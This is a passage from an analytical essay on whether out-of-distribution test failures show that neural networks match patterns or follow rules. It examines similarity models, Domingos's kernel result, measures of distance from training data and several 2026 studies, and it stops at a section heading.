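# Pattern matching or principled reasoning in neural networks: what out-of-distribution tests can and cannot tell apart

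## The inference from falling accuracy to a different mechanism

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, without a programmer writing out the steps. Neural networks now translate, write code and prove theorems, but they often do worse on problems that are less like the examples they learned from. Many researchers infer from this that networks match patterns, whereas people grasp an abstract rule and apply it. Others accept the measurements but think the inference fails.

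### Training, tests and accuracy curves

A network turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, a training program feeds the network one example after another, compares each output with the correct answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the examples are stretches of text, and the correct answer is the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) puts the datasets for this stage at around ten trillion tokens. Developers usually train the model further afterwards, for instance on mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Nobody writes the rules of addition or grammar into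 the weights at any stage. If a network has such a rule, it acquired it because the rule reduced its errors during training. Researchers have to find out afterwards whether it has one.

The training distribution is the range and frequency of the examples a network learned from. Frequency matters because a riddle repeated on thousands of websites shifts the weights far more than one that appeared once on a forum. An out-of-distribution test consists of items that are absent from the training distribution or much rarer there than in the test.

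Researchers usually build such a test by changing a familiar problem in a way that should not affect the method of solving it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) describes a very simple case, arithmetic on longer numbers, where the rule stays the same. For *MemoReason* (2026), researchers swapped the names in documents for fictitious ones and asked nine language models questions about the text. All nine did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names, while on questions whose answers stayed the same, the results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites a test of school mathematics in which adding one seemingly relevant clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

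An accuracy curve plots accuracy against some measure of how far the test items lie from the training data, such as the number of digits in a sum. A flat curve means that accuracy stays the same as the items become less familiar, over the range tested. Many studies report only two points, the familiar version and the altered one, and don't show how accuracy changes between them.

### The argument in four premises

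Suppose two pupils get full marks on a test of single-digit sums. One has memorised all hundred of them, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. The other has learned to add column by column and carry. The teacher then sets 47 + 85. The pupil who can add writes 132, while the pupil who memorised has no stored answer and offers something close to a sum that looks similar. From the marks on the second test the teacher concludes something about what each pupil was doing on the first. The argument about networks has the same form:

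1. A system that has the rule does equally well on every case the rule covers.
2. A system that relies on similarity to stored cases does worse as cases get less similar to them.
3. Neural networks do worse as cases get less similar to their training data.
4. People do not.

Therefore networks work by a different mechanism from human abstraction.

The teacher's conclusion is safe partly because years of experience with pupils have ruled out most explanations other than memorising and carrying. Nobody has that kind of background knowledge about networks. A pupil who can add will also make mistakes on a twenty-digit sum, so premise 1 is somewhat doubtful even for pupils.

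Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, came close to stating the first two premises as a test. They reasoned that a solver with robust abstract procedures should do about as well on altered problems as on the originals, while a solver that relies on shortcuts or on similarity to training data should do much worse. One task was to work out what i j k l should become if a b c d becomes a b c e. Most people answer i j k m. Lewis and Mitchell then gave solvers a fictional alphabet with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of order, or with symbols in place of letters. The rule "replace the last item by its successor" still works, but the strings resemble very little that anyone has written.

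They gave these puzzles to 263 people and to three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simple puzzles, people stayed accurate and the models' accuracy fell sharply, as premises 3 and 4 describe. The models could generally name the next or previous letter in a fictional alphabet, so simply misunderstanding the instructions does not explain the fall. Other results in the study fit less well. On the more complex letter puzzles, people and models both did poorly, on the originals as well as the variants. On puzzles with a grid of digits and one blank, the models' accuracy dropped when the blank moved to a new position but hardly changed when symbols replaced the digits. If unfamiliarity itself caused the decline, the symbols should have lowered accuracy too.

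Later work goes further. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), models scored consistently lower on passive sentences than on active ones, and the paper concludes that people and models generalise in ways that are "quantitatively and qualitatively quite different". The scores support a quantitative difference, but the claim of a qualitative one needs something like the four-premise argument. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argues similarly from a network that interprets a string correctly and then fails on a minor modification of it. Researchers at Arizona State University, whose work is reported in The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, concluded from failures on altered letter tasks that language models are "not principled reasoners". *Disentangling Abstraction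 from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2022) offers a different kind of evidence. People beat network agents on tasks built from abstract rules, but the agents did about as well as people or slightly better on statistically matched tasks without the rules. That comparison does not depend on a decline with distance, and it is harder to attribute to general weakness in the network.

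Several critics think the inference rests on a mistaken view of how people reason. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested its assumption that human reasoning is free of such failures. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. People chose correctly 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and their accuracy varied with details that should not matter. If Ali turns around, a painting to the north of him is still to the north of him, and so is Milwaukee, but people did worse on questions about nearby things such as the painting (58%) than on questions about distant places such as the city (64%). Studdiford and Lupyan accept that language models match patterns but deny that people are so different. *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?* (2019) had made a related argument against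 premise 1, that people rely partly on similarity even when they apply a rule as simple as the one for odd and even numbers, and sometimes judge 798 to be odd.

Nadgir and colleagues argue that pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning are two ends of one spectrum, and that the structure of the training data determines where a network falls on it. When each next token depends only on the last few, a network can learn the short transitions and chain them into solutions longer than any in its training data. They trained transformers, the network design behind current language models, on artificial data of this kind. Some of these networks were trained on as few as one in a hundred billion of the possible solution paths and still gave an appreciable probability to more than 95% of them. When Nadgir and colleagues trained a small language model to solve equations and write out the current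 equation at frequent intervals, its accuracy rose, but it also became more fragile when they inserted a random operation into its working. Interrupting a calculation is different from posing an unfamiliar problem, but the result still makes it harder to treat fragility as the mark of pattern matching, because here fragility increased towards the reasoning end of the spectrum.

### The dispute in 2026

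The success of recent systems has not settled the matter. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay from July 2026, explains why. It discusses large reasoning models, which are language models trained to produce a long "chain of thought", or written working, before they answer. The essay describes their successes and failures as hard to reconcile. Its main examples are consistent with the original publications, though each is narrower than it sounds.

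As an example of success, the essay cites an OpenAI model that "solved a famous open mathematical research problem in one shot" in May 2026. The problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, infinitely many values of n allow arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin later refined the result to allow δ = 0.014. The best upper bound is still about n^(4/3), so the true growth rate remains unknown. The phrase "in one shot" leaves out that OpenAI tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and afterwards measured how often its models succeed on this one. But outside mathematicians checked the proof, and OpenAI says the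 model was a general-purpose one with no special training for mathematics.

The model could not have retrieved that proof as a stored answer, because none existed. The result therefore counts against the most general form of premise 3, which holds that networks fail wherever they lack training data. It counts much less against a weaker version, because the tools in the proof were well known to algebraic number theorists, and a sceptic can say that the model recombined familiar pieces. Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher on AI planning at Arizona State University, holds a similar view. He told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

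As evidence of failure, the essay cites work from the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models did well on visual puzzles by "surface-level" shortcuts. In that study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), solvers had to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, apply it to a new grid and state it in words. With the grids in text form, about 27% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o3 came with a rule that was wrong or that missed the intended idea. The figure for people was about 7%, although the team could not classify roughly a fifth of the rules that people gave. The gap is large, but nearly three quarters of o3's correct answers came with the intended rule, and "shortcuts" describes those answers poorly.

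The essay also mentions a long list of documented failures. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) give such a list in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They distinguish failure at a task from success that is unstable under small changes, and they explicitly leave open whether models reason as people do.

Researchers keep reporting new failures on simple variants. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took well-known riddles and removed the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick to explain. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions, while 100 people averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. The more closely the models had memorised a riddle, the more often they solved it and the less often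 they solved its altered version. This is good evidence that memorised riddles interfere with the answers. However, all nine models ran without an extended reasoning mode and had to reply with one answer and a one-sentence explanation, so we can learn little from this test about models that work at length before answering.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models at their highest effort settings. The best of them, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of 85 visual tasks, while three people averaged 96.1%. But these tasks require careful looking, and a model that misreads a picture may fail before it has to reason about rules.

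So each side can explain away the other's results. Defenders say that the failures belong to old models or odd conditions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, for example, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" study reflected a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Critics say that a model's success does not show how it succeeded. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. OpenAI released a rewritten summary for the geometry proof.

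### Reliability and mechanism

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the question of whether a network will be right on new cases of a given kind with the question of how it produces its answers.

A system can be reliable without having a general procedure, or have one and still make mistakes. A printed table of every sum from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 has 10,000 entries and is perfectly reliable over that range, though it contains no procedure for adding. A tired bookkeeper who knows how to add may get one long column in ten wrong. Someone deciding whether to trust the bookkeeper's totals needs the error rate, which can be read directly from the accuracy curve without assuming any of the four premises.

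Many of the people in the dispute care mainly about reliability. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory has published critical results, told Quanta Magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than why. Melanie Mitchell, the co-author of the letter-puzzle study, grants that a system can be useful even if nobody understands it, but she also wants "the right answer for the right reason". The reason matters because no one can test every case in advance. For example, a user who knows that a table stops at 99 + 99 knows where it will fail, which they could not learn from its perfect score on past questions.

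Reliability is much easier to establish than mechanism. Lewis and Mitchell's scores are enough to support their report that GPT models are less robust than people, at least for those models and puzzles. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) argues that some well-known failures of language models motivate a distinction between reasoning and recall but establish nothing about how a network represents information internally. Researchers can't rely on a model's written reasoning to identify the mechanism either. Kambhampati's laboratory found in 2025 that replacing correct chains of thought with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not lower a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. A researcher quoted in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* calls it in general "impossible" to tell whether a system solved a problem by reasoning or from memory. That may be too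 pessimistic, but scores alone give little reason to reject it.

Nothing definite follows from premises 1 and 2 until "rule" and "similarity" name particular mechanisms, so those terms need defining first. Premises 2 and 3 both depend on "less similar", which then needs a measure of distance from the training data. With the definitions and the measure, one can work out what accuracy curve each mechanism would produce, and so whether premises 1 and 2 are true. Premise 4 has to be judged by the evidence on how people cope with unfamiliar cases. The difference between failing to find a rule and failing to apply it matters for premise 1 and for interpreting the low scores behind premise 3. Even if all four premises are true, the "therefore" still needs support, because it moves from a set of scores to one mechanism among the many that could produce them. The limits of any finite set of results,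 tests on which rules and analogies give different answers, theorems about causal models, and the inspection of a network's internals all bear on that step.

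## What "pattern matching" and "following a rule" claim about a mechanism

"Pattern matching" can describe almost anything a computer does. If a program stores the pattern n + 0 = n, where n stands for any number, then given 47 + 0 it matches 47 to n and returns 47. It does the same with a number that nobody has ever written down. The program is both matching a pattern and applying a rule, because a pattern containing a variable covers every value the variable can take. Critics who say that networks only match patterns must mean something narrower, usually that networks answer a new case by its resemblance to particular old ones. "Following a rule" is just as loose, since it also describes planets, which follow Newton's laws without reasoning.

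Either slogan becomes a hypothesis that could be false only once it specifies what happens between the question and the answer.

### Five ways to add two numbers

Addition is a convenient test case because at least five different mechanisms could produce a correct sum.

| Mechanism | How it works | What it does with 47 + 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Stores questions with their answers and responds only to an identical question | Returns 132 if 47 + 85 is an entry, otherwise nothing |
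| Similarity-based mechanism | Answers a new case by its resemblance to stored cases | Finds neighbours such as 47 + 84 = 131 and 48 + 85 = 133 and draws its answer from theirs |
| Patchwork of heuristics | Combines many partial rules, each valid on some range of inputs | One partial rule gives a last digit of 2, because 7 + 5 ends in 2. Another puts any total of a number from 45 to 49 and one from 83 to 87 between 128 and 136. Only 132 fits both |
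| Noisy rule execution | Applies the right rule, with some chance of error at each step | Adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, adds 4, 8 and 1, and writes 13. Now and then it drops the carry and gives 122 |
| Exact rule execution | Applies the same rule without error | Goes through the same steps and always gives 132 |

"Pattern matching" and "following a rule" are claims about what would happen if someone altered the system. Deleting the stored case 48 + 85 = 133 would change how the similarity-based mechanism handles 47 + 85, but would not affect a mechanism that adds by columns. Disabling the carry, which the lookup table doesn't have, would change the column adder's answer to 47 + 85 from 132 to 122 but leave 23 + 34 = 57 unchanged, since that sum needs no carry.

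"Principled reasoning" here means applying one operation to variables whatever their values, so it covers both noisy and exact rule execution. Critics use "pattern matching" to mean the similarity-based mechanism. The patchwork fits neither term well, because each patch is a small rule with variables but none covers the whole task. The distinction isn't perfectly clear for people either, since someone who adds by columns has usually memorised the single-digit sums and so uses a lookup table as part of the rule.

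### The standard model of similarity

Psychologists have a precise version of the similarity-based mechanism. The Generalized Context Model, which Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s, describes how people sort new items into categories by comparing them with remembered examples. Researchers have since fitted it to the answers of a language model, GPT-J. It has two steps:

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

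probability of an answer = total similarity of the stored cases with that answer ÷ total similarity of all stored cases

Here exp(−c × distance) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −c × distance. An identical case has distance 0 and similarity 1. The constant c sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows.

Suppose a mechanism of this kind has stored five sums and has to answer 47 + 85. Let the distance between two sums be the difference between their first numbers plus the difference between their second numbers, and let c be 1.

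| Stored sum | Distance from 47 + 85 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 47 + 84 = 131 | 1 | 0.368 |
| 46 + 85 = 131 | 1 | 0.368 |
| 48 + 85 = 133 | 1 | 0.368 |
| 50 + 85 = 135 | 3 | 0.050 |
| 40 + 92 = 132 | 14 | 0.0000008 |

The similarities add up to about 1.153. The answer 131 accounts for 0.736 of that, so the model gives it with a probability of 64%, compared with 32% for 133 and 4% for 135. The correct answer has a probability of less than one in a million, because the only stored sum with that answer has almost no similarity to the question.

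This example is slightly unfair to the similarity model, which was built to choose among category labels rather than produce quantities such as sums. A variant that averages the neighbours' answers, weighted by similarity, gives 131.8, which rounds to 132. But its answer can never exceed the largest stored answer, here 135, however large the numbers in the question.

The exponential form has a justification beyond fitting data. Roger Shepard argued for it in *Science* in 1987, starting from the problem of an animal that has eaten one berry safely and meets another of a different size. Shepard assumed that the safe berries occupy a single unbroken range of sizes. The animal knows that the first berry lies in the range but doesn't know how wide the range is or where it begins. If the range has width s and every position that includes the first berry is equally likely, the chance that it also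 includes a berry at distance d is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. The animal then has to average over the possible widths. If the probability density of the widths is c²s·exp(−cs), the average is

∫ c²s·exp(−cs) × (1 − d/s) ds, from s = d to infinity, = exp(−cd)

which is exactly the model's similarity formula. Shepard showed that other plausible distributions of widths give curves close to it, and that data from people and pigeons had roughly this shape. He had to recover the distances from the subjects' own responses, so the law gives the form of the decline and leaves open what counts as near. It also has an odd feature for anyone who opposes similarity to rules. The range of safe sizes in Shepard's argument has sharp edges, like a rule. The gradual decline comes entirely from the animal's ignorance of where the edges are.

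### Where the two notions meet

Nosofsky's full model lets some features count for more than others when measuring distance, which is enough to make a comparison with stored cases look like a rule. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, devised a test that shows how. In their example, a learner sees green diamonds called "dax" and purple diamonds called "fep", then has to name a green circle. A rule about colour and overall resemblance both give "dax". A second learner also sees purple circles called "fep". The colour rule still gives "dax", but the green circle now shares its colour with one group and its shape with the other. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore measure the drop in accuracy from the first condition to the second. No drop indicates a rule, and a large drop indicates reliance on stored examples.

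They tried the measure on points in a plane. A linear model, which can only draw a straight boundary, showed no drop. Gaussian processes, which predict from similarity to the training data, showed a large drop. Neural networks fell between them, and larger networks were closer to the Gaussian processes.

The Generalized Context Model can show no drop between the two conditions on the coloured shapes, even though it only compares the new item with stored ones. Let c be 3, let two items that differ in a feature be 1 apart on it, and give the two names equally many training examples, as Dasgupta and colleagues did. With attention split equally between colour and shape, the model's chance of answering "dax" falls from 82% in the first condition to 62% in the second. With all the attention on colour, it is 95% in both. This is consistent with the measure as Dasgupta and colleagues define it, since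 they call a decision rule-based when it uses as few features as possible. But the absence of a drop doesn't show whether the model applied a rule or compared the item with stored examples.

The same trick works for addition if the distance between two sums is the difference between their totals. Then 40 + 92 is at distance 0 from 47 + 85, and with c at 5 the mechanism answers 132 with a probability of 98%. But to measure that distance, it first had to work out that 47 + 85 is 132. Attention to the relevant feature can stand in for a rule when that feature is as easy to observe as colour, but here the feature is the answer itself, so measuring the distance already requires the rule.

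Pothos (2005), in *The rules versus similarity distinction*, concluded that rules and similarity involve the same kind of process. People call a judgement rule-based when it depends on one or a few of an object's properties, and similarity-based when it depends on most of them, weighted about equally. Many judgements fall in between.

Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, had already defended a sharper distinction, based on how a system matches a new item to what it has stored. Applying a rule requires a strict match to something more abstract than the new item. For example, the rule "if something barks and is furry, it is a dog" leaves out most of an animal's details, and an animal either meets the condition or doesn't. Similarity involves a partial match to something as specific as the new item, as when someone compares an animal with a remembered dog. A strict match to something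 equally specific gives a lookup table, which they call a "memory bank". The same stored information can serve as a rule or as a stored case, depending on how it is used. The information that monkeys like bananas works as a rule when someone applies it to a particular monkey, and as a stored case when someone guesses from it that gorillas like bananas too.

Hahn and Chater answer the argument that each notion can be redescribed as the other. One can turn any rule into a "similarity" measure by counting two inputs as alike when the rule gives them the same output and unlike otherwise. They reply that similarity comes in degrees, depends on shared properties and is greatest for identical items, while this measure has only two values and treats all instances of the rule as identical. One can also describe any procedure for computing similarity as a rule. They accept that a system that explicitly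 represents such a procedure is applying a rule, but one so general that we learn nothing of interest by calling the system rule-based.

Hahn and Chater also concede that different mechanisms can give identical answers. A rule may classify an imaginary creature as a "builder" if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. Comparing the creature with a typical builder can produce the same classifications, and so can a single-layer network. Hahn and Chater still count these as three mechanisms because they differ in how they learn, how easy they are to modify and how they behave with noisy input.

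Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, objected that Pothos had turned the evidence for a rule into its definition. Imagine two people who see the grammatical string MSSX and then judge MSSSX. One counts how many edits would turn the first string into the second, and the other checks the new string against a written grammar. Both accept it. If the test then adds MSSSSSSX, which has much less in common with the original, the second person's method suddenly qualifies as more rule-like, though it hasn't changed. This seems to me<br>

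 a decisive objection wherever the question is how a system reaches its answers, as it is with neural networks.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that people generalise in more than one way. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2012 study by Casale and colleagues in which people learned to sort stimuli into two categories and were then tested on stimuli outside the range they had trained on. They carried the boundary between the categories over to the new range only when it was easy to put into words. Taylor and colleagues take this as a sign that generalising by rule is qualitatively different from other generalising, though they note that some researchers doubt that it has a separate system. They also warn against equating success on new cases with any particular mechanism.

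### Computing a rule without storing one

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information, using a cash register as his example. At the computational level, the question is what the machine computes and why. It computes addition, because that is how prices combine. At the algorithmic level, the question is how it represents numbers and what steps it uses to combine them, for instance adding decimal digits with a carry. At the physical level, the question is how gears or transistors carry out those steps.

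A network can follow the rule of addition in the sense that it computes the right function, without using the rule as its mechanism. For example, a complete table of sums up to 99 + 99 computes the same function over that range as a machine that carries digits. Test scores are direct evidence only about the function, so concluding from falling accuracy that a network uses a different mechanism requires a further inference.

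Researchers disagree about how much the second level must contain. Hahn and Chater hold that a system follows a rule only if a representation of the rule causes its behaviour. A motorist who stops at a red light because he knows the regulation meets this standard, but a planet that moves according to Newton's laws does not. Nor does a mechanical cash register, because its procedure for addition is only built into the machinery. This standard is too strict for the dispute about networks. The register's carrying mechanism works on any digits it receives, which is the ability critics say networks lack, and nobody would call the register a pattern matcher just because it contains no written statement of the rule.

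Hahn and Chater also conclude that standard networks are neither rule-based nor similarity-based. Activation flows through such a network, which does not store its past inputs or match its weights against a new input. Similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, but the network does not compare them, just as similar rocks make similar splashes. If Hahn and Chater are right, evidence that a network does not follow a rule is not by itself evidence that it relies on similarity. Their argument concerned the networks of the 1990s, and a much larger network might still develop internal structures that work as stored cases or rules.

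Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* placed the distinction at the algorithmic level. It treated both ways of generalising as special cases of Bayesian learning, in which a learner weighs every hypothesis by how well it explains the examples. Suppose someone draws numbers at random from an unknown set between 1 and 100, and the first is 16. The set might be the 50 even numbers or the six powers of two from 2 to 64. The smaller set makes 16 only about 8 times as probable, so other hypotheses remain plausible, and averaging over them gives a graded judgement that looks like similarity. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the smaller set makes the examples about 4,800 times as probable, and the same calculation gives nearly all-or-nothing answers that look like a rule. Tenenbaum thought the distinction might still be useful for describing how a mind approximates this calculation.

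### Trained networks as kernel machines

In 2020 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued that every model trained by gradient descent, the usual step-by-step adjustment of the weights, is approximately a kernel machine. A kernel machine stores its training examples and computes its output for a new input as a weighted sum of the input's similarities to them, as measured by a function called the kernel. His result seems to settle that neural networks work by similarity rather than by following rules.

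The derivation is short. The total error is a sum over training examples, so each shift in the weights is a sum of contributions, one from each example. A contribution also changes the network's answer to a new question x, to the extent that the same weights affect both answers. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

y(x) = y₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ eᵢ(t) kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

Here y₀(x) is the untrained network's answer to x, eᵢ(t) is the correction needed on example i at time t, and kₜ(x, xᵢ) measures how much the same weights affect the answers to both x and example i. Domingos's kernel is kₜ(x, xᵢ) accumulated over training.

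A network can add exactly and still fit the theorem's description, in which its answer is a weighted sum of comparisons with its training examples. Suppose a network answers a + b with w₁a + w₂b, starts with both weights at zero, and is trained on two examples, 1 + 0 = 1 and 0 + 1 = 1. Training brings both weights to 1, and the network then adds any two numbers exactly. In the kernel form, the overlap between 47 + 85 and the first example is 47, and the overlap with the second is 85. The corrections from each example add up to 1 over training, so the answer is 47 × 1 + 85 × 1 = 132. Both the rule and the kernel form also describe larger networks that compute exactly, including those in which researchers have traced a procedure for modular addition, as long as they meet the theorem's conditions.

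The result requires that the network's output and its error vary smoothly with the weights, and that training takes vanishingly small steps. It is approximate for real training because real steps are finite. Domingos extended it to training on small batches of examples, but the simple formula does not cover optimisers that rescale each step or carry over momentum from earlier ones, which many developers use.

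A more serious objection is that the result is not a kernel machine in the usual sense. An ordinary kernel machine has fixed coefficients, one for each training example. Domingos acknowledges that when his formula is put in that form, the coefficients and the starting term both depend on the input. The kernel also depends on the path the weights took during training, so nobody can write it down beforehand and use it to predict which cases the network will treat as similar. Finally, the formula describes how training shaped the answer. A trained network can run without access to the training examples, so it does not have to carry out the comparisons in the formula.

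The overlap also need not behave like similarity, because it can be larger for a distant input than for an identical one. Hahn and Chater made this point about a related measure, the inner product of an input with a network's weights. In the small adding network, the overlap of 1 + 0 with itself is 1, while its overlap with 47 + 85 is 47. Premise 2, that a system relying on similarity does worse as cases get less similar to the stored ones, requires a similarity that shrinks with distance, but in this network the overlap grows and the answers stay correct.

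## What it means for a test to be far from the training data

Researchers have no standard measure of the distance that premises 2 and 3 rely on. They use at least six, and the same test item can be close to the training data by one measure and far from it by another.

Suppose a network's training data contain millions of sums, but none with numbers longer than ten digits, and we then test it on the sum of two 30-digit numbers.

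| Measure | What it compares | The 30-digit sum |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Which words, or runs of words, also occur in the training data | Near if the unit is a digit, far if it is a whole number |
| Frequency | How common the item's parts are | Near, because digits and plus signs are very common |
| Length | The item's size against the sizes in training | Far, at three times the longest |
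| New combinations of known parts | Whether the parts occurred, and whether this arrangement did | Each column is one of 200 familiar cases (two digits, with or without a carry), but 30 columns in a row are new |
| Internal representation | The lists of numbers that the network computes for this item and for training items | Depends on the network, and could be near if those numbers mostly reflect that the task is addition |
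| Total variation | The probabilities of items in the whole test and in training | As far as possible, but so is a test of 11-digit sums |

The total variation between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of items. For example, half the training sums might have two digits and half three, while the test has only three-digit sums, in the same relative proportions as in training. Three-digit sums then have probability 1 in the test and 0.5 in training, so the total variation is 0.5. If no test item could have occurred in training, the total variation is 1, its maximum, even if the test items differ only slightly from the training items.

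If the network does badly on 30-digit sums, its accuracy has fallen with distance as measured by length, but when distance is measured by columns, the network has failed on sums with nothing unfamiliar in them. Premise 2 makes it even harder to choose a measure, because it concerns the similarity that the mechanism itself uses, which may not be any of the six. A researcher who uses a different measure from the mechanism's own could find that accuracy doesn't fall with distance, even though the mechanism is similarity-based.

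The measure plotted against distance also matters. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, gave language models pairs of sentences such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book", and counted a model as correct if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They built the same 67 kinds of pair from common words and from words that occur only once in roughly 6 to 60 million words. As the words became rarer, the probability of the grammatical sentences fell steadily, as it should for less common words, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points across seven models. Accuracy fell most where the answer depends on knowing a particular word, such as whether a verb has a passive, and fell little for agreement between words like "this" and "book".

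"New combination" is also ambiguous. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small networks to apply several functions in a row to a string, such as sorting its letters and then keeping the vowels. Most tests count a combination as new if that sequence of functions did not occur in training. But two different sequences can compute the same overall function, and Pruthi and colleagues argue that a test is new only if the overall function did not occur in training. Their networks that output the answer directly scored zero on new sequences of random letter substitutions, where no two sequences were equivalent. In some settings with many equivalent sequences, similar networks scored between 70% and 100%.

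Sequences can also agree on some inputs and differ on others, so researchers have to choose how much agreement counts as equivalence. When Pruthi and colleagues set the threshold at 1% of inputs, accuracy on tests with no equivalent in training was 4%. When they set it at 95%, accuracy on such tests was 84%. They attribute the higher accuracy to weaker equivalences that the 95% threshold missed. That explanation assumes that accuracy depends on equivalence, but the zero score on random substitutions supports it independently.

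### Kinds of shift

A measure of distance gives the size of a change but not its kind. *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli, Dankers and colleagues, 2023) sorts tests of language systems by the kind of shift. In a covariate shift, the questions change but the right answer to any given question stays the same, as when sums get longer. In a label shift, the same questions have different right answers, as when 47 + 85 is 132 in base 10 but 143 in base 9. In a full shift, both the questions and the right answers change. The paper adds a category for "assumed" shifts, where researchers presume a difference from the training data without checking it.

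The four-premise argument requires a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer to each input stays the same. A solver who answers 132 to a question in base 9 may have an excellent rule for base 10 and have missed the change of convention. But whether this change is a covariate shift depends on what counts as the input, because someone who counts the words "in base 9" as part of the question would call it one.

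The taxonomy also classifies shifts by where they occur in a network's training and testing. One study may train a network from scratch and test it on different items. Another may take a language model trained on trillions of tokens, fine-tune it (train it a little more) on a narrow task, and test it on a variant of that task. The variant is new relative to the fine-tuning data, but it may have appeared in the data the model was first trained on.

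### Hidden data, high dimensions and circular measures

Outsiders cannot calculate most of these distances for the leading models, because the developers do not publish the training data. Researchers use substitutes, such as the outside collection of text from which White and Arase took their word frequencies. This is probably good enough for ranking English words, since a word that is rare in one large collection is usually rare in another. An outside collection is a much less reliable guide for a particular puzzle, which may have appeared in thousands of practice problems that a developer generated privately. The test items may then be closer to the training data than the researcher thought, whether the model's score is high or low.

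The second difficulty is geometric, and knowing the data would not remove it. Many people picture an unfamiliar item as one outside the range of the training data, where a network has to extrapolate rather than interpolate. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define this range exactly. They treat each item as a point, with one coordinate for each number that describes it, such as the brightness of a pixel. The range is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. They argue that in any dataset with more than 100 dimensions, a new item almost surely falls outside the hull.

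A new point can lie outside the convex hull of the training data even when it comes from the same distribution. For example, a million training points might each have 100 coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squares of the coordinates average 1, so each point lies about √100 = 10 from the centre. A new point drawn the same way is also at about 10 on the line from the centre through it. The training points' positions along that line are standard normal values, and the largest of a million such values is about 5. A flat boundary at 7, perpendicular to the line, therefore separates the new point from all the training points, so the new point is outside their hull. It would take about 10²³ training points to expect even one of them to reach 10.

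How the items are encoded matters as much as the number of dimensions. If the coordinates of a sum are its two numbers, then 47 + 85 is the point (47, 85), well inside the hull of the other sums up to 99 + 99. Networks that read text in effect receive each symbol as a row of zeros with a single one. In that code, no sum lies inside the hull of the others, because averaging the other sums' rows can't reproduce its own. So 47 + 85 is an extrapolation even for a network trained on all 9,999 other sums.

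Networks get many new items right, so being outside the hull cannot explain their failures. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of extrapolation is a doubtful guide to how well a network will generalise. A reply, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), objects that images often lie in a space with far fewer dimensions than they appear to have. That may well be right, but measuring distances in that space requires finding it first.

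A researcher could avoid these problems by using whatever measure of distance best predicts the errors. This is sensible for deciding when to trust a network, but it is circular as support for premise 3. If "far" means "where the errors are", every solver does worse with distance, including a bookkeeper who occasionally drops a carry. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines its distance for length this way, as a non-decreasing function of the extra error the network makes at the new length. A fitted measure need not be circular if the researcher fits it on some items and predicts the errors on others, because the prediction can fail.

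### A test with known training data

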